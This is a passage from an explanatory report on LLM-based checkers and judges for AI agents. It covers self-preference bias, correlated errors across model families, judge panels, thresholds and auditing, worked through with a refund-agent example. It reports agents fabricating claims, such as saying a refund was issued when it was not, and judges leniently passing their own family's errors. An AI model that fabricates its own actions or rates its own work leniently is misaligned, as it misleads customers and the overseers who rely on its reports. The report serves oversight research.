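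The order of the answers was a bigger problem than model family. The judge chose a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the two answers swapped places. Anyone who uses a model to compare two drafts should run the comparison in both orders and treat different winners as a tie.

Some studies find that models show little bias toward models in their own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) had large Gemma, Llama and Qwen models compare feedback on stories, much of it from smaller models in the same three families. The researchers report only minor family preferences, which they reduced further by taking a majority vote.

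Leniency towards related models is only one reason to use an unrelated model as a checker. An unrelated checker may also find more errors, depending on which errors each model can detect, as the next section discusses.

### Reducing the bias

Besides using a new conversation, a company can change what it asks the judge to do. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was much stronger when judges chose between two outputs than when they checked one output against a list of criteria or gave it a score. Criteria alone don't eliminate self-preference, however. When Ansari and colleagues removed the scoring criteria from 100 of the medical questions, self-preference hardly changed, at 1.26 places.

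Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better of two answers on each of five qualities (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity) and took the majority choice. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average among the most biased models. They compared this method with scoring each answer by itself, so part of the improvement may come from choosing between two answers rather than from separating the five qualities.

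A panel of judges can reduce the effect of one member's bias. When Pombal and colleagues combined GPT-5's verdicts on code with those of four judges from other families by majority vote, the ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's code and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's code. But the panel was still about four times as likely to pass GPT-5's failing code as code from unrelated models, and it needs five model calls instead of one.

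## Does a checker from another model family catch more?

A checker from another model family is the obvious remedy for a model that judges its own work too kindly, and some products already include one. GitHub (2026) announced in May that Rubber Duck, a reviewing agent in its command-line coding tool, uses a Claude model to review the work of GPT models and GPT-5.5 to review the work of Claude models. GitHub argues that a different perspective catches different kinds of errors. But even an impartial checker can miss an error. If the refund agent picks the wrong order because the customer's message is ambiguous, a model from another company may read the message the same way.

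### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues measure a checker's value by its verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the outputs it accepts minus the accuracy of the generator alone. Let *a* be the generator's accuracy, *t* the share of right outputs that the checker passes and *f* the share of wrong outputs that it passes. Then

gain = *at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*) − *a*.

Suppose the generator gets 800 of 1,000 outputs right. A checker that accepts 95% of the right outputs and 60% of the wrong ones accepts 760 right and 120 wrong, so 86.4% of the outputs it accepts are right. The table compares this checker with two others.

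| Right outputs passed | Wrong outputs passed | Correct verdicts | Accuracy of accepted outputs | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 84.0% | 86.4% | 6.4 |
| 90% | 30% | 86.0% | 92.3% | 12.3 |
| 99% | 60% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 6.8 |

The checker in the last row gives the most correct verdicts, but it passes twice as many wrong outputs as the strict checker in the row above. Its gain is therefore little more than half as large, and a company that chose a checker by accuracy would choose the wrong one. But the strict checker rejects 220 of the 1,000 outputs, and 80 of those were right.

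The measure assumes that the generator tries again after each rejection until the checker accepts. In Lu and colleagues' tests of 144 model pairs, the formula predicted the real improvement better when the generator had ten attempts than three. An agent that has already paid a refund can't try again. For such an agent, the gain applies only to the outputs the company releases, and someone has to handle the rejected ones.

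### Checks by the same model, a relative and an outsider

In late 2025, Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, as solvers and checkers on nine benchmarks ranging from Sudoku and school mathematics to factual questions. The main comparison covers 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Checking helped least when a model checked its own answers, slightly more when it checked another model from its own family, and most when it checked a model from a different family. Models that solved more problems did not benefit more from checking their own answers. They accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, and slightly fewer of those from other families.

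Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from self-checks because they already check themselves while solving. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Four families are too few to establish the cause, since they differ in many other ways. A more informative comparison is within the two Qwen families, where versions with reasoning training gained less from checking their own solutions, and more from checking those of other families, than versions without it.

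Many errors can remain even when a model checks its work as it goes. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification? (2026)* examined ten agents on command-line tasks. The agents tried to verify a finished solution 99.5% of the time. When a check reported an error, it was right 92.7% of the time, but the checks missed many errors, and the agents repaired only about half of those they found. A second checker would therefore still have many errors to find, and Lu and colleagues' result suggests that the same model is unlikely to find them by looking again.

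Part of the difference between families may come from the generators. The strict checker in the table gains 25 points with a generator that is right half the time, 12.3 with one that is right 80% of the time, and only 3.3 with one that is right 95% of the time. A strong model has few errors to find when it checks its own answers, while its average across other families includes much weaker generators. The rate at which it accepts wrong answers doesn't depend on how many there are, but a strong model's mistakes may be harder for any checker to spot.

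Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems in *Verification Mirage*. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged the wrong answers of all six without knowing which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than the other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.3 to 8.5. At those ratios, a checker that would accept half of comparable errors from other models would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

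A model's preference for its own text can't be the whole explanation. When Jin and colleagues asked a model to answer the question again without seeing the earlier answer, it repeated the same error or a compatible one in 79% of cases. It misread the image the same way even with no text of its own to favour. Medical images are an unusually hard test, and five of the models accepted far fewer wrong answers on general image questions.

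Family is also only a rough guide to how alike two models are. Lu and colleagues took 108 pairs of models from different families and measured how similar each pair's solutions were in meaning. The checker accepted more of the generator's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar.

### How often two checkers accept the same false claim

Suppose the company keeps the agent's self-check, adds a second checker, and releases a message only if both accept it. A false message then reaches the customer only when both checkers wrongly accept it. How often this happens depends on how accurate each checker is and how often they make mistakes on the same messages.

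Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that each checker accepts. For any false claim, let *E*₁ be 1 if the first checker accepts it and 0 if not, and define *E*₂ in the same way for the second. The product *E*₁*E*₂ is 1 only when both accept, so its average is the share of false claims that get through. The covariance of *E*₁ and *E*₂ is this average minus *p*₁*p*₂. The error correlation *ρ* is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). Rearranging gives

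shared acceptance = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The term *p*₁*p*₂ is the overlap expected if the checkers' errors were unrelated. The rest comes from their tendency to fail on the same claims.

| First checker accepts | Second checker accepts | Error correlation | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 1 | 20.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
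| 20% | 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

If the two checkers' errors have a correlation of 1, the second checker adds nothing. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 removes 1.6 points of shared error. Replacing one checker with another that makes half as many mistakes removes 3.5 points, even at the same 0.36 correlation, because better accuracy shrinks both terms of the shared error and lower correlation shrinks only one. The second checker also adds its own false alarms.

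### Do different families make different mistakes?

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applied this formula to 15 open-weight models from five families, with up to 405 billion parameters. The models judged whether fixed claims from five datasets were true. To compare families, the researchers used two kinds of probe that read each verdict from the model's activations.

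| Probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | Both accept, same family | Both accept, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Errors were clearly less correlated between models from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was about the same, and slightly higher with the logistic probe. Two of the five families contributed only one model each, so these two models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the logistic figure was 8.4% for both kinds of pair, and the mass-mean figures stayed at 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for cross-family pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models were paired mattered far more than whether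 they came from the same family.

A company's checker would normally write its verdict, often after some reasoning, so results from probes may not carry over exactly. Neither model had written the claims, so the study measures shared blind spots and can't detect a model's leniency towards its own work. Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that such leniency might make errors more correlated.

They also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the truth. The company asks both checkers about a claim and its opposite, such as "the agent refunded order W2890441" and "the agent did not refund order W2890441". If both checkers accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, so the test misses the error. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the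 test found 30% to 78% of shared errors in verdicts taken from their text output, depending on the dataset.

Other studies have found that models often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models from one leaderboard on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

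Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2.2 points on the first leaderboard and 6.6 on the second. Accuracy mattered more on the first leaderboard, where agreement on errors rose by about five points if one of the two models was a standard deviation more accurate. Two strong models from rival companies can therefore give the same wrong answers more often than two weak ones from the same company. Choosing models from two companies also doesn't guarantee that the models are different. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

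Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, their agreement beyond chance is

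(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

The full version, called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and takes the models' probabilities into account.

Nine judge models then marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model got only 41% right on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model got 51%.

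Newer work also finds that different models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)*, models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models (2026)* found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates, with no clear difference between related and unrelated models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* found correlated errors even between LLM judges and a separate type of judging model.

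Judges differ more when they assess agents' work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios? (2026)* reports a manual review of the mistakes made by three judge models. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research tasks, GPT-5.4 and Gemini accepted partial or nearly correct work, while Claude was strict about facts and formatting. A strict judge could catch some errors that a permissive one misses, but a company would have to find out which model is strict on its own tasks.

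### One review of each kind

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 longer pieces of work, including code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each piece had five planted errors and was apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers were Opus 4.6 itself in a fresh session, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models.

GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.3 and the original model 28.6, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside reviewer, scored 24.0. However, the reviewers found partly different errors. One review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), significantly more than the 64 (42.7%) found by two reviews by the original model.

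The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing model families. On the pieces where all the reviews succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gap that could be due to chance. Results also depended on the kind of work. The original model had the highest F1 on code (40.7, against 37.2 for GPT-5.4), but GPT-5.4 was well ahead on tutorials (42.1 against 24.5).

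The records behind these figures have serious gaps. Song is the only author, and the planted errors and same-model reviews come from Song's earlier preprints. The same-model results exist only as files that an AI session transcribed, without the raw output. In one run, 92% of the error descriptions appear word for word in the script that wrote the files, so Song excluded that run and treats the rest as unverified. The program that counted matches could give a review credit for naming the right line even if it didn't identify the error. It also compared the reviews with Korean descriptions, although 20 of the 30 same-model reviews in the main comparison were in English, which may have lowered their scores. Song disclosed all of this. Both headline percentages are also the highest from any combination of runs. Across all combinations, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and same-model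 pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%.

About 9% of outside reviewers' false alarms came from gaps or differences in the reviewer's knowledge, and most of these wrongly claimed that some feature or tool didn't exist. A checker that has no information about a company's new software may likewise flag a correct reference to it as a fabrication.

### A test on agents that write records

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test for a company because it used current models and agents that changed records. Six agents, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, completed paperwork in a simulated hospital department. In nearly half of the cases, one document contained a plausible but misleading statement. For example, a transfer letter named the wrong side for a collapsed lung. Before each write, 11 fixed rules and then an LLM checker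 could block it and return it for revision.

| Safeguards | Tasks with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% |
| Rules | 16.7% |
| Rules and LLM checker | 13.2% |

The LLM checker reduced serious errors by 3.5 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.7 to 6.3. The open-weight model Gemma-4-31B checked all six agents, so it was checking its own work for one agent and another family's work for the other five. Eminovic and colleagues detected no difference between agents in how much the safeguards helped, but they had too few cases to measure the effect for any single agent.

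They then replaced the checker with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents. This gave the Gemma agent, which had been checking itself, a stronger checker from another family, and gave Qwen3.8-27B, which already had an outside checker, a stronger one. The two agents' errors rose by an estimated 2.1 points, with a margin from a decrease of 4.3 to an increase of 8.4, so a modest improvement remains possible. With the original checker, 68% of blocks stopped correct actions. Claude blocked about half as many actions, but its blocks were no more likely to be justified.

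The misleading documents probably explain much of this. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the cases that contained one, whether or not they then made an error, and 58% of their seriously wrong statements in those cases cited it. The checker had access to the same documents, so a model from another family had no better evidence than the agent.

### Panels of judges

A larger panel might do better than two checkers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), the panel members solved each problem themselves instead of grading answers. Qwen3-235B first made 12 attempts at each problem. Software then chose among them using the most common answer from a panel that included DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. The table compares this method with taking the most common of the 12 answers and with having a single model score them. The last column shows the result of always choosing a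 right answer when there was one.

| Test | Most common of 12 | Single model's scores | Panel | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

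The panel beat the single model's scores on every test. On AIME, the 20-point lead over the most common answer is a difference of only six problems out of 30, but the lead on OlympiadBench was measured across 674 problems.

Liu attributes the gain to less correlated errors. The correlation was 0.68 between repeated attempts by one model, 0.52 between different models of the same family, and 0.47 between models from different families. Most of the drop therefore came from using a different model, and only a little from changing family.

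When the panel agreed, its answers were reliable on mathematics but not on knowledge questions. A unanimous panel was right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 76.9% on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. Some of the shared errors on GPQA came from a convention that every model applied, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another.

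A mathematics problem contains everything a panel of models needs to solve it, but a customer's message doesn't show whether a refund went through. The models checking a refund agent therefore all have to read the same log and give verdicts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel much closer to this. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither, as a claim checker does. The majority choice of 100 people counted as the right answer.

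To estimate how much independent information the panel contained, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. Adding judges with the same correlation can never bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Five judges already provided 1.96.

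The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time on the main dataset, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed on the main dataset, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Having the judges reason before they answered made their errors more correlated.

Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because people also disagreed about many of the sentences. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes. Using judges from different families helped little, since the error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are from different families.

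The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to panels, because Kohli needed the right answers to identify that judge. A company with no labelled examples might pick the worst judge, and a panel protects against that. If the company has a few hundred labelled examples, it can look for the best judge and may not need the other eight.

A panel also can't choose a right answer that none of its members gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On open-ended mathematics, all the models failed on the same 5.2% of questions, more than twice the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. So a company that has measured how often two checkers fail together may still underestimate how often a whole panel does. Voting usually falls well short of the limit, which is the share of questions that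 at least one member answers correctly. On the questions about Colombian law, at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but their majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Could a checker judge its own work? | What the study measured | Effect of a different model or family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Yes | Accuracy of accepted answers | Clear gain across families |
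| Jin and colleagues | Yes | Wrong answers accepted | Fewer accepted when another model wrote them |
| Gorbett and colleagues | No | False claims that both models accept | Almost none |
| Kohli | No | Independent votes in a panel | Small |
| Song | Yes | Planted errors found | More found by one review of each kind than by two same-model reviews |
| Eminovic and colleagues | In one of six cases | Serious errors in records | None detected |

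Outside checkers did best in studies that compared them with a model judging its own answers. When no model on the panel had written the material, changing family made little difference. The most likely explanation is that most of the benefit comes from not having a model check itself, and less from using another company's model. Liu's correlations are consistent with this. None of these studies settled the question by giving the same outputs to the model that wrote them and to an equally accurate pair of checkers, one from the same family and one from another. Pombal and colleagues also found GPT-5 very lenient towards code from its relative gpt-oss-120b, which is evidence against treating any model from the same family as a safe substitute for an outsider.

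A checker's strength can matter more than its model family. Song's weakest outside reviewer did no better than the original model, and in the formula above, halving one checker's error rate helped more than a realistic drop in correlation. A company that replaces a strong self-check with a cheap model from another family may catch fewer errors.

The benefit also depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found larger gains in logic and mathematics, where checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Checking a factual answer takes roughly the same knowledge as giving it, so a checker that lacks the fact can't help, whichever model family it comes from. Comparing a refund claim with a short log is probably more like checking a Sudoku grid. Deciding whether an unusual request falls within the refund policy is more like answering a factual question, where models tend to share misconceptions.

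New evidence helps a same-model checker, as it helps a self-critique. *VeriHarness (2026)* lists other aids: the checker can compare several attempts and investigate where they differ, check one claim at a time, or follow a list of checks based on past failures. Jin and colleagues tested a method of this kind on questions about images. The model answers the question again, turns the difference between the two answers into a narrow question about the image, and answers that new question without seeing either earlier answer. With this method, the model accepted wrong answers 14.6 points less often than with the best alternative that judged the image without seeing the proposed answer.

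A company can choose a second checker for its agent by testing candidates on messages it knows to be false and counting how many get past both checks. Suppose the refund agent's self-check passes 40 of 100 false messages. One candidate passes 20, including 18 that the self-check also passed. Another passes 25, including only 12 that the self-check also passed. The second candidate misses more false messages on its own, but using it would let 12 reach customers instead of 18.

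## How do companies set thresholds, act on flags and audit their checks?

After choosing a check, a company has to decide which outputs to hold and what to do with them. Suppose its agents write 1,000 closing messages, of which 50 (5%) contain a fabrication. The check catches 80% of the fabrications and wrongly flags 10% of the sound messages.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 40 | 10 | 50 |
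| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The check reduces the share of released messages that contain fabrications from 5% to 1.2%. But a person who reviews all 135 flagged messages will find fabrications in only 40 of them (30%).

The share of flags that are correct falls as fabrications become rarer, from 67% when 20% of messages contain one to about 7% when 1% do. As a company improves its agent, its reviewers will therefore spend a larger share of their time on false alarms. For half the flags to be correct when 5% of messages contain a fabrication, the check would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 4% without missing more fabrications.

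These figures assume one check per conversation. False alarms accumulate across steps as they do across claims, so ten independent checks of this kind would flag 65% of sound conversations.

### Setting the threshold

A company can make a score-based check stricter or more lenient by moving the threshold. The best position depends on three costs. Let *M* be the cost of releasing a faulty output, *D* the cost of holding any output (the reviewer's time and the customer's wait), and *F* the extra cost of holding a sound one, for example when a retry spoils it. If *p* is the chance that an output is faulty, releasing it costs *pM* on average and holding it costs *D* + (1 − *p*)*F*. Holding is cheaper when

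*p* > (*D* + *F*) / (*M* + *F*).

The costs in this table are invented.

| Output | Miss (*M*) | False alarm (*F*) | Delay and review (*D*) | Hold if the chance of a fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A remark about the bottle's colour | $5 | $1 | $3 | 67% |
| A message that $54.04 is on its way | $60 | $1 | $3 | 7% |
| The same message, to a customer who can't wait | $60 | $1 | $20 | 34% |
| A refund of $2,000 | $2,000 | $1 | $3 | 0.2% |

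No single threshold suits all four. For the large refund, the company would in practice hold every case for review, because few scores can reliably distinguish a 0.2% risk from a 0.4% risk. The formula also assumes that the reviewer finds and fixes every fault in a held output.

It also needs a true probability, and a self-critique score is not one until someone has calibrated it. A company without calibrated scores can instead compare thresholds on labelled messages. Suppose a stricter threshold catches 90% of the 50 fabrications but wrongly flags 24% of the sound messages. It misses 5 fabrications instead of 10, but raises 273 flags instead of 135. At $3 per flag plus another $1 per false alarm, the stricter threshold costs $547 more, so it saves money only if each missed fabrication costs more than about $109.

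The timing of a check matters as much as its threshold. A check can prevent an action only if it runs before the tool call, so a company needs one before the agent makes a payment, deletes a mailbox or emails a confidential file, even though the check slows the agent down. For actions that are easy to reverse, such as labelling a support ticket, a later check is often good enough.

### What to do with a flagged output

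| Response | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The output is unnecessary or could do serious harm | The customer gets no answer |
| Regenerate | The error is a slip, and the check has identified it | The model repeats the error or spoils a sound output |
| Switch model | The first model keeps making the same error | The second model is weaker or makes the same error |
| Escalate | The evidence is ambiguous or a mistake would be expensive | The reviewer is slow, or also gets it wrong |

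The accounting and consulting firm EY matches its response to the type of error. Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues, in *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, recommend blocking claims that have no source and having a person review invented citations. If an output refers to a file or an identifier that doesn't exist, the system should catch the error before sending the output and decline to answer. They recommend calculators and database queries for invented numbers and wrong sums, and claim checkers and human review for misread regulations.

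Shoeibi and colleagues also warn that human verification does not scale across a large organisation. At five minutes each, the 135 flags above would take a reviewer more than 11 hours, most of it spent on sound messages. A company can reserve human review for cases that the other responses can't resolve.

Software can easily regenerate a rejected draft, but retrying until a draft passes the check can let a false one through. Suppose the refund tool is down and the agent says in every draft that it issued a refund. If the check has an independent 20% chance of missing each false draft, there is a 49% chance that at least one of three drafts will pass. The software should therefore limit retries and give the agent the missing evidence, such as the tool's error message, instead of just asking for another draft.

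Switching to a cheaper model can increase fabrication. In *A Multi-Agent Platform for Automated Enterprise Analytics and Insight Generation*, Manoj, Vijayakrishna and colleagues (2026) ran the same data-analysis system on four models. An LLM judge rated 93.0% of the answers free of hallucinations with GPT-4.1, 82.1% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 74.2% with Llama 3.1 70B.

### Cleanlab's test

Huang and Mueller (2025), in *Automated Hallucination Correction for AI Agents*, tested escalation and regeneration on τ²-bench. The article comes from Cleanlab, which sells the scoring tool used in the test. Huang and Mueller claim that acting on low scores cut agents' failure rates by up to 50%.

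The tool scores each message or tool call before the customer sees it or the software runs it. In the escalation test, the whole conversation went to a person as soon as one score fell below the threshold. In the regeneration test, the agent received its flagged output with an explanation of the problem and wrote a new version, and the software kept whichever version scored higher. The agent ran on GPT-5, and GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and older OpenAI model, did the scoring.

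For escalation, Huang and Mueller counted failures only among the conversations that stayed with the agent. The article's text doesn't say how many conversations went to a person, and the value of the result depends on that number. Suppose the agent fails in 20 of 100 conversations. Here are two ways to halve the failure rate:

| | Careful escalation | Heavy escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations escalated | 20 | 60 |
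| – of which the agent would have failed | 12 | 16 |
| – of which the agent would have succeeded | 8 | 44 |
| Conversations left with the agent | 80 | 40 |
| Failures among those | 8 (10%) | 4 (10%) |
| Successes by the agent | 72 | 36 |

With heavy escalation, the company's staff handle 60 conversations, 44 of which didn't need them, and the agent completes fewer than half as many tasks as it would without the check. According to the article, lower thresholds produced larger reductions. A lower threshold should escalate fewer conversations, so this statement may be backwards.

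The regeneration test is easier to interpret, because the agent keeps every conversation. Huang and Mueller report a higher success rate in all three areas of τ²-bench (airline, shop and telecom). However, the benchmark measures whether the agent completed the task, so a higher success rate doesn't show that the agent fabricated less. None of the article's three examples involves a fabrication. In one, the agent made several tool calls at once against its instructions. In another, it looked up details it didn't need, and in the third, it searched for a fleece jacket when the customer wanted a wool coat.

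In each example, one run failed without regeneration and another succeeded with it. Agents' results vary from run to run, so some of these successes might have happened without regeneration. In another set of tests, GPT-4.1-mini was both the agent and the scorer, so it was checking its own work. Cleanlab has published the code, so a company can repeat the test and count the escalations.

### Auditing what the check passes

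Reviewers who see only flagged outputs can count the false alarms but not the misses. To estimate both, an audit has to include outputs that the check passed, and the reviewers should not know which ones those are.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran an audit of this kind in *MMEnterprise-Bench*, though on test questions instead of agents' work. Their benchmark has 1,613 questions about simulated emails, chats, reports and other workplace records. Language models checked each question for ambiguity, wrong answers and insufficient evidence. Three people then reviewed 50 questions the models had accepted and 50 they had rejected, without seeing the models' decisions. A question counted as rejected by the reviewers if at least one of them rejected it.

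| Models' decision | Rejected by at least one person | Rejected by no one |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 0 | 50 |
| Rejected | 29 | 21 |

The models were strict, since 42% of the questions they rejected drew no objection from any reviewer. A benchmark can discard good questions with little harm, but a company that held so many sound messages would keep customers waiting. The reviewers were also the benchmark's own authors.

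If reviewers find no faults in a random sample of 50 accepted items, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a share *b* of all accepted items were bad, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − *b*)⁵⁰, which is 5% when *b* is 5.8%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. To bring the limit down to 1%, reviewers would have to find no faults in about 300 items.

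For the company with 1,000 closing messages, a limit of 6% is useless because only 5% of the messages contained a fabrication before the check. Finding no fabrications in an audit of 50 passed messages therefore wouldn't show that the check had helped. If 10 of the 865 passed messages contained fabrications, a random sample of 50 would include none of them more than half the time.

Some audits are even smaller. In *EnterpriseBench*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a judge from a different model family to score agents on simulated consulting interviews, but they audited its scoring on only 20 cases.

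An audit also has to weight its two samples, because the check passes many more messages than it flags. Suppose reviewers find 30 fabrications in 100 flagged messages and 3 in 300 passed ones. Scaled up to all 135 flagged and 865 passed messages, these results suggest that the check caught about 40 fabrications and missed about 9, a miss rate of about 18%. But three missed fabrications are too few for a precise estimate, and the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 38%.

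Reviewers also need the tool results, without which the annotators in Gurram's study overlooked fabrications.

### Correcting a measured failure rate

If the company reported its 135 flags as a failure rate of 13.5%, it would overstate the true rate almost threefold. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. Let *g* be the share of outputs that the check flags, *c* the share of faulty outputs that it catches, *a* the share of sound outputs that it wrongly flags, and *b* the true failure rate. Then

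*g* = *cb* + *a*(1 − *b*), so *b* = (*g* − *a*) / (*c* − *a*).

In the example, *b* = (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, the true rate of 5%. With this check, the share of flagged outputs overstates the failure rate when the true rate is below 33% and understates it when the true rate is higher. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula, provided the denominator is not zero. The denominator is zero when a check flags faulty and sound outputs equally often, in which case its flags carry no information about the failure rate.

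The company has to estimate *c* and *a* from outputs that people have labelled, and small errors in these estimates can greatly change the calculated failure rate. If the check flags 12% of sound messages instead of 10%, the same 135 flags imply a true failure rate of 2.2%. If it flags 8%, they imply 7.6%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues therefore give a confidence interval that reflects uncertainty in both the flags and the human labels. With labels for 100 faulty and 100 sound messages, the simpler version of their formula gives a margin of ±8.6 percentage points around an estimate of 5%. Labelling 1,000 sound messages instead of 100 reduces the margin to ±4.0 points. Labels for sound messages help most here because most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms. They recommend labelling a small pilot set first, then using the results to decide how many labels of each kind to collect.

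The company could also ignore the check and have people label a random sample of 200 messages. The margin of error would be about 3 points, compared with 8.6 points if it used 200 labels to correct the check's results. When fabrications are this rare, the check is more useful for finding them than for estimating how often they occur.

### When the agent or the checker changes

A correction or threshold that works for one agent may fail for another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a study from the job-search company Indeed, Fiedler (2026) had two judge models mark answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows each judge's quality (*c* − *a* in the formula above), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for an uninformative one.

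| Subject | Judge | On Gemma 3's answers | On Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The differences in mathematics could be due to chance, but in biology both judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers. Leniency towards a related model can't fully explain this, because Mistral Large, from another family, had the same problem. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models gave a confident but wrong result, in which the less accurate model appeared better.

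Suppose the company upgrades its refund agent, and fabrications fall from 50 to 20 per 1,000 messages. The remaining ones are subtler, so the check catches only half of them and misses 10, as many as before the upgrade. It raises 108 flags, of which only 10 are right. If the company applies the old correction, it will estimate a failure rate of 1.1%, when the true rate is 2%.

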